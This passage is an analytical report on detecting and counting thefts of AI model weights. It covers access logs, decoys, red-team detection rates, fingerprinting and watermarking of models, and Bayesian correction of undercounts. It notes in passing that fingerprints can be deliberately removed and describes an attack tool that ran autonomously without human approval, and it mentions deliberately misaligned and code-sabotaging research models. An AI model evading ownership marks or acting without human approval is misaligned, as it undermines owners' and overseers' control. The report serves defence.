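One defence did work. The inspectors tried dozens of times to contact internet addresses known to belong to malicious software, and the government's filters blocked every attempt. Such filters can only block addresses that somebody has already identified as dangerous.

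Even working software might not detect a model. The inspectors tested whether the software could detect personal information, such as social security numbers, which follow a known format. Weights are just long runs of numbers, so the owner would have to write rules for them, for example based on file type and size.

### Unusual behaviour by users

An owner can also compare an account's activity with its usual pattern. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, a report on a later test at an infrastructure organisation, describes how this exposed the testers on one important server. They were using a stolen digital key that gave full control of other machines, and the defenders noticed that logins with the key came at odd times and lasted unusually long.

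This works less well against an insider whose job includes copying models. Some insiders seem to stay hidden for months. In Mandiant's cases involving North Korean IT workers, the median time to discovery was 122 days.

### An inventory of every copy

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and in practice no two different files share one. An owner who has recorded the hash of every checkpoint can confirm within minutes that a file found online is an exact copy. This still works after five years, when the log that might have shown who took the file is probably gone.

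A hash can't identify an altered copy. Miqu surfaced in compressed form, so its hash would not have matched that of Mistral's uncompressed original. The owner has to compare the models themselves to recognise such a copy.

An inventory is mainly useful for showing the owner where all the copies are, and therefore whose logs to check, because it can't reveal a theft itself. Keeping one up to date is hard. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General found that the department had no complete list of its cloud systems, partly because staff had bought some of them with government payment cards. The department banned such purchases in 2015, but staff made 2,118 card payments to cloud companies between January 2016 and the introduction of an approval process in 2021. The inspectors picked eight recent card payments and found that seven were for services missing from the cloud office's register.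 Eight hand-picked payments can't give a reliable rate for the whole department, but the 2015 inspection had found the same problem with all 16 card-bought services it examined.

Another gap arises when a model leaks through an outside partner, as miqu did, because the owner then depends on records that the partner may not keep. Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, publishes a yearly report on data breaches. The latest edition found that 48% of confirmed breaches involved a third party, up from 30% a year earlier, according to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026). "Involved" is broad, so the share of thefts that happen on a third party's computers could be lower.

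### What decoys measure

A decoy can be a fake checkpoint in a storage folder or a password that opens nothing. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so an alert from a decoy deserves more attention than an access log entry showing that a researcher opened a real model.

Suppose a hypothetical group stores four decoy checkpoints next to one real one, and taking a decoy sets off an alarm. A thief who takes one checkpoint at random has an 80% chance of setting off the alarm, and a thief who takes the whole folder is certain to. The decoys could therefore work well against outsiders but fail to detect theft by a colleague who knows which checkpoint is real and has no reason to touch the others.

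Decoys on the open internet measure attempts rather than thefts. Symantec's false AI service received more than 127,000 requests, including some that tried to open configuration files that might contain passwords. None can have been a theft of weights, because there was no model behind the service.

The number of requests is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. Help Net Security reports that one attack tool sent the decoy its own full instructions, which were to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval. A single tool could therefore account for a large share of the requests. Techzine reports that by the end of January 2026, one campaign looking for servers that connect AI models to other software accounted for 60% of the attack traffic recorded by another firm, Pillar Security.

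Symantec's count is good evidence that people will quickly find and probe an AI service left open to the internet. To estimate thefts from it, we would need to know how often such attempts succeed against real systems and how often the intruder then copies a model. The people it recorded were also mostly looking for any model they could use at someone else's expense, so it is weak evidence of how many thieves want a particular laboratory's research models.

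### How often defenders notice a test attack

Red teams are security testers who attack an organisation with its permission to see whether its staff notice. These exercises are among the best available evidence on how often defenders detect intrusions, because the testers know exactly what they did. Two of CISA's published exercises ended with 13 actions meant to provoke a response, such as creating a new administrator account or sending out a gigabyte of mock sensitive data.

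| Test | Staged actions | People responded | Only software responded | No reported response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, infrastructure organisation, published 2023 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| CISA, infrastructure organisation, published November 2024 | 13 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Interior Department Office of Inspector General, cloud system, published 2024 | More than 100 | 0 | 0 | All |

CISA describes the reactions in words, so sorting them into these columns takes some judgement. Its summary of the 2023 case goes further than the table and says the organisation detected nothing, although CISA's own list of results includes an isolated computer, a file removed by antivirus software and reports from four users. In the 2024 case, CISA could not see everything the defenders did, so the defenders may have noticed more than it recorded.

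Of the 13 actions, sending out the gigabyte of mock data most resembles copying a model. The first organisation didn't react to it. At the second, a filter probably stopped the first attempt, but another attempt succeeded. Hours later the organisation cut off the testers' connection and their access to the computer they had used. That was too late to stop the data leaving, but a late alarm can still lead to a theft being counted if the owner then works out what was taken. CISA doesn't say whether this organisation did.

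The testers meant both sets of 13 actions to attract attention, so a leak count would presumably miss more thefts by someone trying to stay hidden. In the 2023 case, the testers tried to stay hidden in the months before those actions. They reached several of the organisation's sites and saw no sign that anyone had noticed, although CISA described the organisation's defences as mature. In the 2024 case, the defenders removed much of the testers' access during the quiet phase, but only after CISA had told them about the weakness that the testers used to get in.

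The secret test of the federal agency has no comparable list of actions. CISA told the agency's security team about the test after five months, when the team did not appear to be investigating. But the agency's software had isolated several of the testers' tools, though staff did not always check such alerts as part of their daily routine. System administrators had also spent weeks looking into strange network activity without the security team knowing. In terms of the five steps from event to count, people had seen a trace, but nobody had connected it to the full intrusion.

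One clear result shows that detection can improve. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *The U.S. Department of the Interior's Cyber Threat Detection and Defense Controls* (2022) reports that the department detected simulated attacks on its public-facing systems in 2021 and responded as agreed. Three years earlier, inspectors had found that many alerts from similar tests went unnoticed. But the 2021 tests were broad and did not imitate an attacker with the time to concentrate on one target. They also tested whether the department noticed attacks coming in, and the later cloud tests showed that the department could miss data going out.

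We should be careful about turning any of these results into a general detection rate. The hundred-odd misses at the Interior Department all involved one system with the same weak software, so they mostly repeat a single finding. CISA may also prefer to publish its most instructive tests. But the agency says it rarely finds defenders who can quickly secure and monitor the directory that controls an organisation's accounts, which suggests that the weaknesses in its published cases are common.

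### Why the median time to discovery is misleading

Commercial statistics look much more encouraging. In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time from the start of an intrusion to its discovery was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage cases, the median was 122 days. Organisations first found the evidence themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%.

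Mandiant can only investigate an intrusion after someone has discovered it, so its figures omit thefts that nobody ever notices rather than counting them as very long delays. The median would be 14 days whether organisations discovered nearly every intrusion or one in a hundred.

Better detection can raise the median time to discovery. In an invented example, owners discover 40 noisy thefts after 5 days each and never discover 60 quiet ones, so the published median is 5 days. If better monitoring then reveals every quiet theft after 122 days, the median rises to 122 days, even though owners now find all 100 thefts instead of 40. The rise in Mandiant's median from 11 to 14 days is similarly ambiguous. Mandiant thinks it reflects the number of espionage and North Korean IT worker cases in 2025, but an increase in known cases could come from more intrusions or better detection.

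The figures on who discovers a breach have the same gap, and they include many cases in which the attackers wanted their victims to know. Criminals who demand a ransom have to contact the victim, and in Mandiant's ransomware cases the attackers revealed the breach 44% of the time. Excluding the 14% of all cases in which attackers announced themselves, outsiders revealed about 40% of the rest (34 of the remaining 86 percentage points), but they could rarely reveal the theft of a model that the thief kept private.

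Verizon's report also covers only known breaches. Verizon (2026) reports that 31% of them began with attackers exploiting a software weakness, which had overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way in. That ranking may partly reflect how easy each way in is to detect or reconstruct. Neither company's figures measure the share of thefts that owners discover, which we need to correct a count.

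### Research groups on ordinary storage

The organisations in these tests were government bodies and infrastructure operators, and most had staff whose job was to watch for intruders. A university group that keeps deliberately misaligned models on a shared cluster or a rented cloud account probably has fewer defences. Its chance of noticing a copy may well be closer to the 5% in the earlier illustration than to the 60%, although no published test has measured it.

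A group may also wrongly assume that the university is watching its systems. The federal agency's defenders did not monitor one important type of network traffic because they wrongly believed that their parent organisation was monitoring it. A university's security office may not know that a folder of adapters contains anything dangerous, especially if a researcher opened the cloud account with a payment card. The group should at least find out who receives the alerts for its storage and tell them which files matter.

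Some of the remedies are inexpensive. The group can give each researcher a separate account, keep its access logs for years, and list every checkpoint and adapter with its hash and the name of everyone who has received a copy. If its storage produced 100,000 log entries a day at 500 bytes each (invented but plausible numbers), a year of logs would take up about 18 gigabytes, roughly as much as one model with nine billion weights. In the earlier example, a contractor copied a checkpoint and put it online a year later. Logs kept for only 90 days would have expired nine months before the file appeared online. If the group had kept them for years, it could at least look up who had opened the file.

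Collaborators need the same arrangements. Before sending a model to another university, the group can ask how long that university keeps access records and who would see an alarm.

The group can also test itself by copying a harmless file of the same size to an outside account and waiting to see whether anyone asks about it. A few such tests would give it some evidence about its detection probability, and can also reveal easily fixed faults. In the CISA test published in November 2024, the organisation had an alert for new administrator accounts, but it was switched off when the testers created one. After the testers and the organisation discovered this, the organisation switched the alert on, and it worked the next time.

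## Recognising a copy by its weights, behaviour or outputs

A list of hashes identifies only exact copies. Before people post a model or build a service on it, they may compress it, fine-tune it for a new purpose, or merge it with another model by averaging the two sets of weights. The owner then needs a test that still works on the altered copy.

Some tests rely on a fingerprint, a property the model already has, and others on a watermark, a signal the owner adds. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the words this way in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, but point out that many researchers don't. One paper calls teaching a model a secret reply "instructional fingerprinting", and another calls it "backdoor watermarking".

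Any test for copied models can miss a real copy or match an unrelated model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) defines the true positive rate as the share of models derived from the original that the test detects, and the false positive rate as the share of models derived from other originals that it wrongly matches.

| Method | Input | Test statistic | Access needed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
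| Comparing weights or internal activity | Two models, sometimes with sample texts | Similarity between the models | The suspect model's weights | A similarity score or p-value |
| Secret triggers | Prompts that only the owner knows | Share of prompts that draw the secret reply | Ability to send prompts | A success rate |
| Watermarks in text | Text from the suspect model | Excess of words that a secret key favours | Usually only the text | A z-score or p-value |

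### Comparing weights and internal activity

The simplest test, comparing two weight files number by number, can miss a copy because a model's internal units have no natural order, so two files can list the same units differently and still hold the same model. Good methods therefore compare quantities that don't depend on the order. According to Liu, Wang and colleagues, HuRef, published in 2024, extracts such quantities from the weights of both models and scores how similar they are.

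Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, reduce each weight matrix to one number. They multiply the matrix by its own transpose and find the eigenvalues of the result, which show how strongly the matrix amplifies its input in different directions. They then measure how quickly the larger half of the eigenvalues falls off:

α = 1 + n / [ln(v₁/v₀) + ln(v₂/v₀) + … + ln(vₙ/v₀)]

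The values v₁ to vₙ are the larger half of the eigenvalues, and v₀ is the next largest. For example, if a matrix has eigenvalues 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.2, then n is 3 and v₀ is 1, so α = 1 + 3/ln 64, or 1.72. Doubling every weight would multiply all the eigenvalues by four, but their ratios, and therefore α, would stay the same.

A standard language model has seven kinds of weight matrix in each layer. For each kind, Zhang and colleagues rank the layers of two models by α and correlate the two rankings. They average the seven correlations to get the similarity between the models. To find where an unknown model came from, they pick the known base model with the highest similarity. There is always a highest match, even if the real base model is missing from the collection, so an investigator also needs to check that the match is close.

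Other methods compare the internal activity of two models as they process the same text. REEF measures the overall similarity of that activity. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, borrow a technique from brain imaging. They run ten passages through both models, sort each model's neurons into 64 groups that tend to be active together, and track each group's activity from token to token. They correlate every group in one model with every group in the other and report the highest of the 4,096 average correlations.

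That score was 0.95 for Meta's LLaMA 2 and the chat version derived from it, and REEF gave the same pair 0.99. But REEF gave only 0.74 when it compared the chat version with Vicuna, another LLaMA 2 descendant trained on 370 million more tokens. A Chinese-language descendant scored 0.998 after 13 billion more tokens. Because related models can score so differently, choosing a cut-off is hard. Liu, Ning and colleagues call their score an indicator, not a definitive yes-or-no test.

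A p-value is easier to interpret. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) starts by assuming that two models began training from separate random weights. It simulates copies of each model that would have been equally likely under that assumption, then checks whether the real pair is unusually similar. If the real pair were more similar than all of 999 simulated pairs, for example, the p-value would be 1 in 1,000. The test identified every related pair among the 210 pairs formed by 21 public models, and it still worked when one model had been fine-tuned extensively.

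These methods can show that two models share an ancestor, which is enough to recognise a stolen model that its owner trained from scratch. But if a deliberately misaligned model is a public model with an adapter added, a fingerprint that survives fine-tuning will also match everyone else's versions of that public model, and can't easily tell them apart. The group could instead subtract the public model's weights from the suspect model's and compare the difference with its own adapter, which should be a much more specific test.

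An investigator can use any of these methods on a posted file such as miqu. They don't work on a model that a thief runs behind an online service, because outsiders can't see its weights.

### Secret triggers

An owner who can only send messages to a suspect service can use a trigger, which is a secret prompt that draws a secret reply. In instructional fingerprinting, the owner fine-tunes the model on a few such prompts, each paired with a fixed reply that an unrelated model would be very unlikely to give. The owner then sends the prompts to the suspect service and counts how many draw the right reply. *FPEdit* (2025) adds triggers by directly editing a small part of the weights instead.

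In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) teach the model private facts instead of fixed replies. They wrote more than 300 short texts about six members of two invented families and trained the model on them. To test a suspected copy, they give it the first half of each private text and of some ordinary texts, then measure how closely its continuations match the real second halves. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen private text gets a closer match than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so a model that has never seen the private texts should score about 50%.

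A trigger can also be a whole subject or language. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, study a method in which the model carries a faint statistical mark whenever it writes French. A secret key divides the possible next tokens into a "green" group and a "red" one at every step, and the owner trains the model to favour green tokens. If a share γ of tokens is green and an unmarked model writes T tokens, we should expect γT of them to be green. The test compares this with G, the number of green tokens actually found:

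z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Hwang and colleagues count a model as marked if z is above 4, which an unmarked model would reach about 3 times in 100,000. With γ at 25%, an unmarked model would be expected to produce 50 green tokens in a reply of 200 tokens, and a single reply would need 75 (37.5%) to pass the threshold. A thousand replies of that length would need only 25.4% green tokens, although the number of tokens counted would be somewhat smaller because they discard repeated phrases first. An owner who can send many prompts can therefore use a much fainter mark.

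### Watermarks in text

Some companies are starting to watermark all the text their models write. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced this for future Claude models and said several other major providers were doing the same to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the commitment covers models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026.

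Most watermarks of this kind are little use for finding stolen weights. Te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) explain in *WoE Wrote It?* that the owner's text-generating software adds the mark, and a thief doesn't have to use that software. A mark has to be in the weights themselves to survive theft.

One method works on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small sub-networks called experts. The owner secretly chooses a few experts and trains them to make tokens from a secret list more likely. To test a piece of text, the owner runs it through the original model, sees where the chosen experts become active, and checks whether the tokens that follow come from the list unusually often.

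This test needs only some text from the thief, so it could reveal a stolen model that outsiders can't reach, such as one a criminal uses privately to write fraudulent emails. Someone would still have to suspect that a stolen model wrote the emails and collect enough of them.

A model trained on watermarked text can also inherit the watermark. *TextSeal* (2026) calls such a watermark radioactive, and tests for it by checking whether the new model has inherited the watermark's preference for certain tokens. Its strongest result had a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰, but came from a test designed for models with open weights.

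Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, need only the suspect's answers. Their test has four steps:

1. Collect the suspect's answers to questions on one subject, such as mathematics. Also collect answers from the owner's model, marked with the real secret key and with many dummy keys that the owner has never used in public.
2. For each set of answers, calculate how a small reference model's weights would have to change to make those answers more likely.
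3. Remove the changes that ordinary unmarked models have in common, because these mostly reflect the subject and the format of the answers.
4. Rank the keys by how closely their remaining changes match the suspect's. If the real key beats 999 dummy keys, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

*Asking Back* (2026) puts the mark in the way a model interacts with users rather than in its choice of words. The mark carried over with 89% relative fidelity to models built on Gemma, but with only 45% to those built on Qwen. A marked model may also be able to pass on its mark without writing anything. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the marked model only scored another model's answers, and the other model picked up the mark by training on those scores.

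A hit from one of these tests doesn't prove a leak, because a commercial model's customers can collect its text and train on it without copying the weights. A hit is stronger evidence of a leak if the laboratory never released the model, because outsiders could then have got its text only from a leaked copy or from transcripts that the laboratory had published or lost.

### How well the tests survive ordinary changes

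The next table gives measured results for several methods. Quantisation, a common form of compression, stores each weight less precisely, and pruning removes the weights that matter least.

| Method | Before changes | After changes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional fingerprinting | 100% of triggers work | 0–87.5% after fine-tuning; soon lost in merging | Should be rare, because the reply is secret |
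| KinGuard | Score of 100% | 62–100% after fine-tuning; near 100% after merging | An unmarked model scored 55% |
| FPEdit | Triggers work | Near-perfect after quantisation; 99–100% after light merging, 58% after heavier merging | 0% in tests |
| French watermark | Detectable | Still detectable after quantisation, pruning and fine-tuning, at suitable settings | About 3 in 100,000 |
| Secret experts | 92.5% detected | 60–66% after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning; 79–81% in a new model trained on its text | 1% |
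| Watermark Basins | 45–79% of models trained on marked text | Holds after quantisation and pruning; weaker after more training on clean text | 0.1% |

KinGuard's and FPEdit's percentages are not directly comparable. KinGuard's lowest score, 62%, is only seven points above the 55% that an unmarked model scores. FPEdit's 58% is the share of triggers that still worked when the merged model was 70% marked and 30% unmarked. Unrelated models never gave the secret replies in FPEdit's tests, so an owner with ten triggers would almost certainly still recognise that merged copy.

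Instructional fingerprinting can still be useful when few of its triggers work. After one round of fine-tuning on Qwen 2.5, only 12.5% of the triggers still produced their secret reply, but even one such reply would be strong evidence of copying. On LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3, none worked after fine-tuning on any of three public sets of everyday instructions. People who fine-tune a stolen model for ordinary reasons could therefore erase the fingerprint without knowing it existed.

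These figures for instructional fingerprinting come from Xu and colleagues, who compared four methods under the same conditions. Their comparison is the most useful one for triggers, though one of the four methods is their own. Chain & Hash kept at most 10% of its triggers after fine-tuning, while ProFlingo kept 74–100% on LLaMA 2. ProFlingo searches for odd prompts that already draw a distinctive reply, so it doesn't change the model. That makes it attractive for a model trained from scratch. But if its prompts survive fine-tuning, a prompt found in a public base model may also work on versions that other people have fine-tuned from the same base.

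In Watermark Basins, the detection rate depends on how many tokens the watermark considers at once. Among 1,200 models trained on marked text, Chang and colleagues detected 79% when the window was one token and 45% when it was three. The best earlier method that used only a model's answers detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. A negative result applies only to the subject tested, so a suspect model that tests negative on mathematics could still have learned from the owner's text on another subject.

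Deliberate removal defeats many published fingerprinting schemes. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten schemes and completely bypassed eight of them, and they bypassed the other two most of the time. The hit rates in the table are therefore better estimates for thieves who don't try to remove the fingerprint than for those who do.

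### A separate mark for each copy

If every authorised copy of a model carries its own mark, the owner can tell which copy leaked. The simplest way to do this is to give each collaborator a copy with a different trigger. If miqu had carried such a mark, Mistral could have identified the customer from the file alone.

With many recipients, the owner can use combinations of marks. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes drawing up one large set of triggers and giving each copy a random selection. To identify a leaked copy, the owner tries every trigger and looks for the recipient whose selection matches. If each copy has a 24.3% chance of getting each trigger, as in one of the paper's tests, two copies will either both have or both lack a given trigger 63% of the time. With 20 triggers, the chance that two copies have exactly the same selection is 0.63^20, or about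 1 in 10,000.

That would be plenty for a laboratory with five honest collaborators, one of whom loses a file. Recipients who work together to hide the source are harder to detect. The same paper reports nearly perfect detection of groups of three when the full set contained more than 2,048 triggers, or about 500 in each copy.

Adding hundreds of different marks by ordinary fine-tuning would also be expensive. In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a separate network that reads a description of a mark, such as a trigger and a customer's ID, and immediately produces a small adapter that adds it. They judge a mark successful if it passes a statistical test at the 5% level, which is reasonable for checking whether the network works but far too lenient for accusing a customer.

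Giving each recipient's copy a separate mark helps the owner count leaks as well as assign blame. Two altered versions of a stolen model probably come from one leak if both carry the same recipient's mark, and from two if the marks differ. The mark identifies only whose copy escaped, though, and that recipient may have been hacked, so the owner still needs the recipient's access logs to find out what happened.

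### Why a better test adds little

A test can only recognise a copy that has surfaced and that someone has decided to check. We can include these conditions in the detection probability:

p = d + (1 − d) × s × c × f

The owner detects the theft at the source with probability d. If the owner misses it, the copy surfaces with probability s, someone checks it with probability c, and the test recognises it with probability f. Each of the last three probabilities is conditional on the steps before it. Together, s, c and f replace the single number that an earlier section used for surfacing and recognition.

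Suppose d = 0.1, s = 0.3, c = 0.5 and f = 0.9, all invented values. Then p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.22. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

| Change | Detection probability p |
|---|---|
| None | 0.22 |
| Perfect test (f = 1) | 0.24 |
| Someone checks every surfaced copy (c = 1) | 0.34 |
| Better alarms at the source (d = 0.3) | 0.39 |

Researchers have worked hard to improve f, but even a perfect test would barely raise p in this example. If thieves removed every mark (f = 0), p would fall only to 0.1. The test matters more when nearly every copy surfaces and someone checks it. If s and c were both 0.9, raising f from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise p from 0.46 to 0.76.

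Checking is difficult partly because the triggers are secret. A platform that hosts models can't look for a trigger that only the owner knows, and the owner may not hear about a suspicious model on a small foreign site. Owners could share some triggers with the large platforms and keep others in reserve. This would raise c, but someone at a platform might leak the shared triggers.

If owners disclosed only half of the leaks they discovered, a public count would include just 11% of leaks in the first example.

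### False matches in large scans

An owner might try to raise c by scanning every public model. With 2 million models and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the scan would produce about 200 false matches. If one of the models were a real copy and the test had a 90% chance of detecting it, only about one match in 220 would be real, on average. Adding all the matches to a list of leaks would greatly inflate the count, and correcting for missing cases would multiply the false entries too.

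In a scan of this size, the rates in the earlier table would produce 60 false matches at 3 in 100,000, 2,000 at 0.1%, and 20,000 at 1%. Those rates are low enough for checking a single suspect but too high for searching through everything. To expect fewer than one false match, the owner would need a rate below 1 in 2 million.

It is also hard to prove that a test is this reliable. FPEdit had no false alarms in its tests, but by the earlier rule for zero counts, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n after n tests without a false alarm. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 unrelated models, and below 1 in 2 million takes 6 million. A test with a mathematically derived p-value avoids this problem if its assumptions hold. But Chang and colleagues' ranking can't give a p-value below 1 in 1,000 with 999 dummy keys, and each extra key requires generating another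 set of answers.

The owner can avoid many false matches by testing in stages. Reading models' published descriptions is quick and might narrow 2 million models to 5,000 with the right size and structure. At a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000, testing those 5,000 would produce an average of half a false match. A second, independent test with the same error rates would remove nearly all the remaining false matches, and the two tests together would keep 81% of real copies (0.9 × 0.9). Narrowing the search also saves work, because sending 1,000 prompts to each of 2 million models would mean generating 2 billion replies.

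However, the two tests must fail for different reasons. If a deliberately misaligned model was built from a public one, two tests that recognise only that public model would produce the same false matches. A trigger test followed by a comparison of the weights with the group's own adapter would be a better combination.

### Marking a deliberately misaligned model

A research group can prepare for a leak without changing its model by keeping a copy of every adapter and the exact version of the public model it belongs to. It can then compare their weights with those in a suspect file. This only helps if a thief posts the weights. To recognise its model behind an online service, the group would probably have to add something to the model that identifies it.

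A few secret triggers with harmless replies seem the best choice for most groups. The triggers can differ for each collaborator, and the replies should be unrelated to the trait under study. If the group shares only an adapter, the triggers have to be in that adapter. The group should add the triggers after the main training, since later fine-tuning can erase them, and then check that the misaligned trait is still there. It can roughly estimate f for its own model by fine-tuning and compressing a test copy and counting how many triggers survive.

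But adding triggers could disturb the experiment. A trigger is an input that sets off a hidden behaviour, and many misaligned models are built to have such a behaviour. Suppose the group with the code-sabotaging model from the earlier example asks another team to find the hidden behaviour. The team might find the added trigger instead and report a success, or a detection method might react to traces of that trigger in the weights. The group can reduce the problem by adding the same triggers to the harmless control model, which keeps the comparison fair. It should also state in its paper that the models carry marks, without revealing the triggers.

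Other kinds of mark can do more damage, and standard tests may not show it. Hwang and colleagues re-examined an earlier version of the French watermark, whose developers had reported little loss of quality. Accuracy on a French benchmark fell slightly, from 64% to 61%, but an AI judge's average score for the model's stories fell from 7.8 to 3.7 out of 10. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely another model finds the text, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. A group that checked only the benchmark would not know that the watermark would badly affect an experiment on how a misaligned model writes to users.

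Hwang and colleagues reduced the harm by favouring green tokens only where they were already nearly as likely as the model's first choice. In two settings, this kept perplexity within 4% of the unmarked model's. Te Lintelo and colleagues report that their secret experts lowered benchmark accuracy by an average of only 0.4% but raised perplexity by 14%.

A mark that appears to improve a model can still be a problem in research. Training on KinGuard's family stories raised LLaMA 2's average benchmark accuracy from 55.9% to 58.8%. Xu and colleagues present this as evidence that their mark is harmless, which is fair for a commercial model, but in an experiment a three-point change in either direction could be as large as the effect under study. A mark like the one in *Asking Back* seems even less suitable, because it changes how the model interacts with people, which is often what researchers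 want to measure.

The group can run its main experiment on both a marked and an unmarked copy before deciding. If the results differ, it can keep the unmarked copy for its own research on a closely monitored system and send only marked copies to collaborators. If someone stole the unmarked copy, the group could recognise it only by its weights, because it would have no triggers.

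## Correcting a count with an estimated detection probability

We can estimate only the product λ × p from a count of known leaks. Statisticians call λ and p non-identifiable here because we can't separate them, however many leaks we count. To correct the count, we need evidence about p from another source.

A laboratory can estimate its detection probability by making test copies of a harmless file and counting how many its staff notice. Biologists run similar trials at wind farms. *Evidence of Absence (v2.0) Software User Guide* (Dalthorp, Huso and Dail, 2017) describes software that estimates how many birds and bats die there. Search teams count carcasses, but they overlook some, scavengers remove others first, and some fall outside the searched area. Field staff therefore place carcasses at known locations and record how long they last and how many the searchers find.

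A log entry that expires before anyone reads it is missed by the count, like a carcass that a scavenger takes before anyone finds it. A staged copying should include this loss too, so the testers should let the laboratory follow its usual routine instead of asking staff to check the logs the next morning.

### Describing what we know about p

If we knew p exactly, we could divide the count by it. We always have to estimate p, though, and Dalthorp and colleagues recommend dividing the count by the estimate only as a "reality check". The result can be badly biased when p is small, and the method fails completely when the count is zero.

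The usual alternative is Bayesian. We start with a prior, which is a distribution showing how plausible each value of p is before the test, and update it with the results. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, a and b. Its density is proportional to:

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

The mean of the beta distribution for p is a/(a + b). If a and b are both 1, the distribution is flat, so every value of p is equally plausible. Each staged copying adds 1 to a if someone notices it and 1 to b if nobody does.

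To correct a count we have to divide by p, so we need the average of 1/p. Multiplying the density by 1/p lowers the exponent of p by one, and integrating gives:

mean of 1/p = (a + b − 1)/(a − 1)

If we know nothing about p and use a flat prior, a − 1 is zero and the expected total number of leaks is infinite, even after a single known leak. This happens because p could be very close to zero. If we were sure that p was at least 1% and thought all higher values equally plausible, four known leaks would give an expected total of about 19. If we were sure only that p was at least one in a million, the expected total would be about 55. The estimate then depends mainly on the smallest p we are willing to consider, which nobody has measured.

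A flat prior on the detection probability isn't neutral either, because it gives a 50% chance that laboratories notice more than half of all thefts. That seems optimistic for a research group on a shared cluster.

### An example with 20 staged copyings

Suppose several laboratories pool their private incident logs, which cover 200 laboratory-years and contain four thefts of model weights. The laboratories discovered all four through their own monitoring. Testers then stage 20 thefts on the same systems, and the laboratories notice three. These numbers are invented.

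The three hits and 17 misses turn the flat prior into Beta(4, 18). The mean of p is 4/22, or about 18%, and there is a 90% chance that p lies between 7% and 33%. We can now estimate the total number of thefts in two ways:

- Dividing the count by the mean of p gives 4 × 22/4, or 22.
- Multiplying the count by the mean of 1/p gives 4 × 21/3, or 28.

The answers differ because lowering p raises the total by more than raising p by the same amount reduces it. Suppose p is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. Its mean is 20%, which gives a total of 20. But the total is about 40 if p is 10% and about 13 if p is 30%, and the average of those totals is nearly 27.

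If there had been 22 thefts, an average of four would be known. The figure of 22 is also close to the median for the true total, since in this example there is an even chance that the total is 21 or fewer. Either 21 or 22 is therefore a suitable middle estimate.

The figure of 28 is the average over all the totals that are possible given the four known thefts. The true total has only about a one in three chance of being higher than 28, but some of the possible totals are much higher and pull up the average. The average is the better figure for estimating expected harm, or for deciding how much to spend on prevention, if each theft does about the same damage. Over 200 laboratory-years, it gives a rate of 14% a year, compared with 2% from the four known thefts alone.

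Both figures should have a range. The 90% range for the total is 8 to 69, which covers both uncertainty about p and chance variation in how many thefts the laboratories noticed.

More staged copyings would narrow the range, but only up to a point. If the laboratories noticed 30 out of 200, the two estimates would be 26 and 27, so the choice between them would hardly matter. But even if we knew that p was exactly 15%, the 90% range for the total would still run from 11 to 50, because only four thefts are known.

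The calculation also needs a prior for the leak rate. The figure of 28 assumes that, before we saw the count, the rate was as likely to be between 1% and 2% as between 10% and 20%, or in any other range whose top is double its bottom. If we assumed instead that every rate was equally plausible, the expected total would rise to 49. That assumption gives a lot of weight to enormous leak rates, which are consistent with only four known thefts if p is tiny. Dalthorp and colleagues had a similar problem with small carcass counts. The first version of their software treated every possible number of deaths as equally plausible, and they replaced this with a prior that often gives lower and more accurate upper limits. With counts as small as ours, anyone publishing a corrected total should say which prior they used.

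### What statisticians use to separate the two

Stoner, Economou and Drummond, in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, trace the standard model for underreported counts to a 1993 paper by Winkelmann and Zimmermann. This model also gives the λEp formula. Economists soon applied the model to workers' absences, and others have since used it for crime, disease and natural hazards.

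Stoner and colleagues explain that even if researchers relate λ and p to different factors, they cannot estimate the overall level of either from the data unless some of the counts are known to be complete. Researchers have to add information, usually validation data or an informative prior.

Validation data are observations for which the true count is known. *Sparse Bayesian modelling of underreported count data* (Dvorzak and Wagner, 2016) uses such data together with a method for selecting which factors matter. Blood tests of a whole workforce can provide validation data for laboratory infections. For model weights, the nearest equivalent would be a thorough forensic examination of some randomly chosen systems. This would still miss any theft whose traces had disappeared, so the estimated detection probability, p, would be too high.

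In simulations by Stoner and colleagues, adding some complete counts reduced uncertainty more than tightening the prior did. Fully examining a few laboratories might therefore help more than debating the likely value of p at length.

When complete counts don't exist, researchers use an informative prior, which uses outside evidence to rule out some values of p or make them less likely. Stoner and colleagues did this for tuberculosis in Brazil, where the World Health Organization had estimated, with some uncertainty, that the authorities detected 91%, 84% and 87% of cases in 2012, 2013 and 2014. The team combined these estimates into a prior centred on about 88%. They then widened its 95% range from 77%–94% to roughly 70%–96%, because their simulations had shown that a prior only slightly off centre could make the resulting ranges too narrow. The corrected figures suggested that tens of thousands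 of cases might have gone unreported each year.

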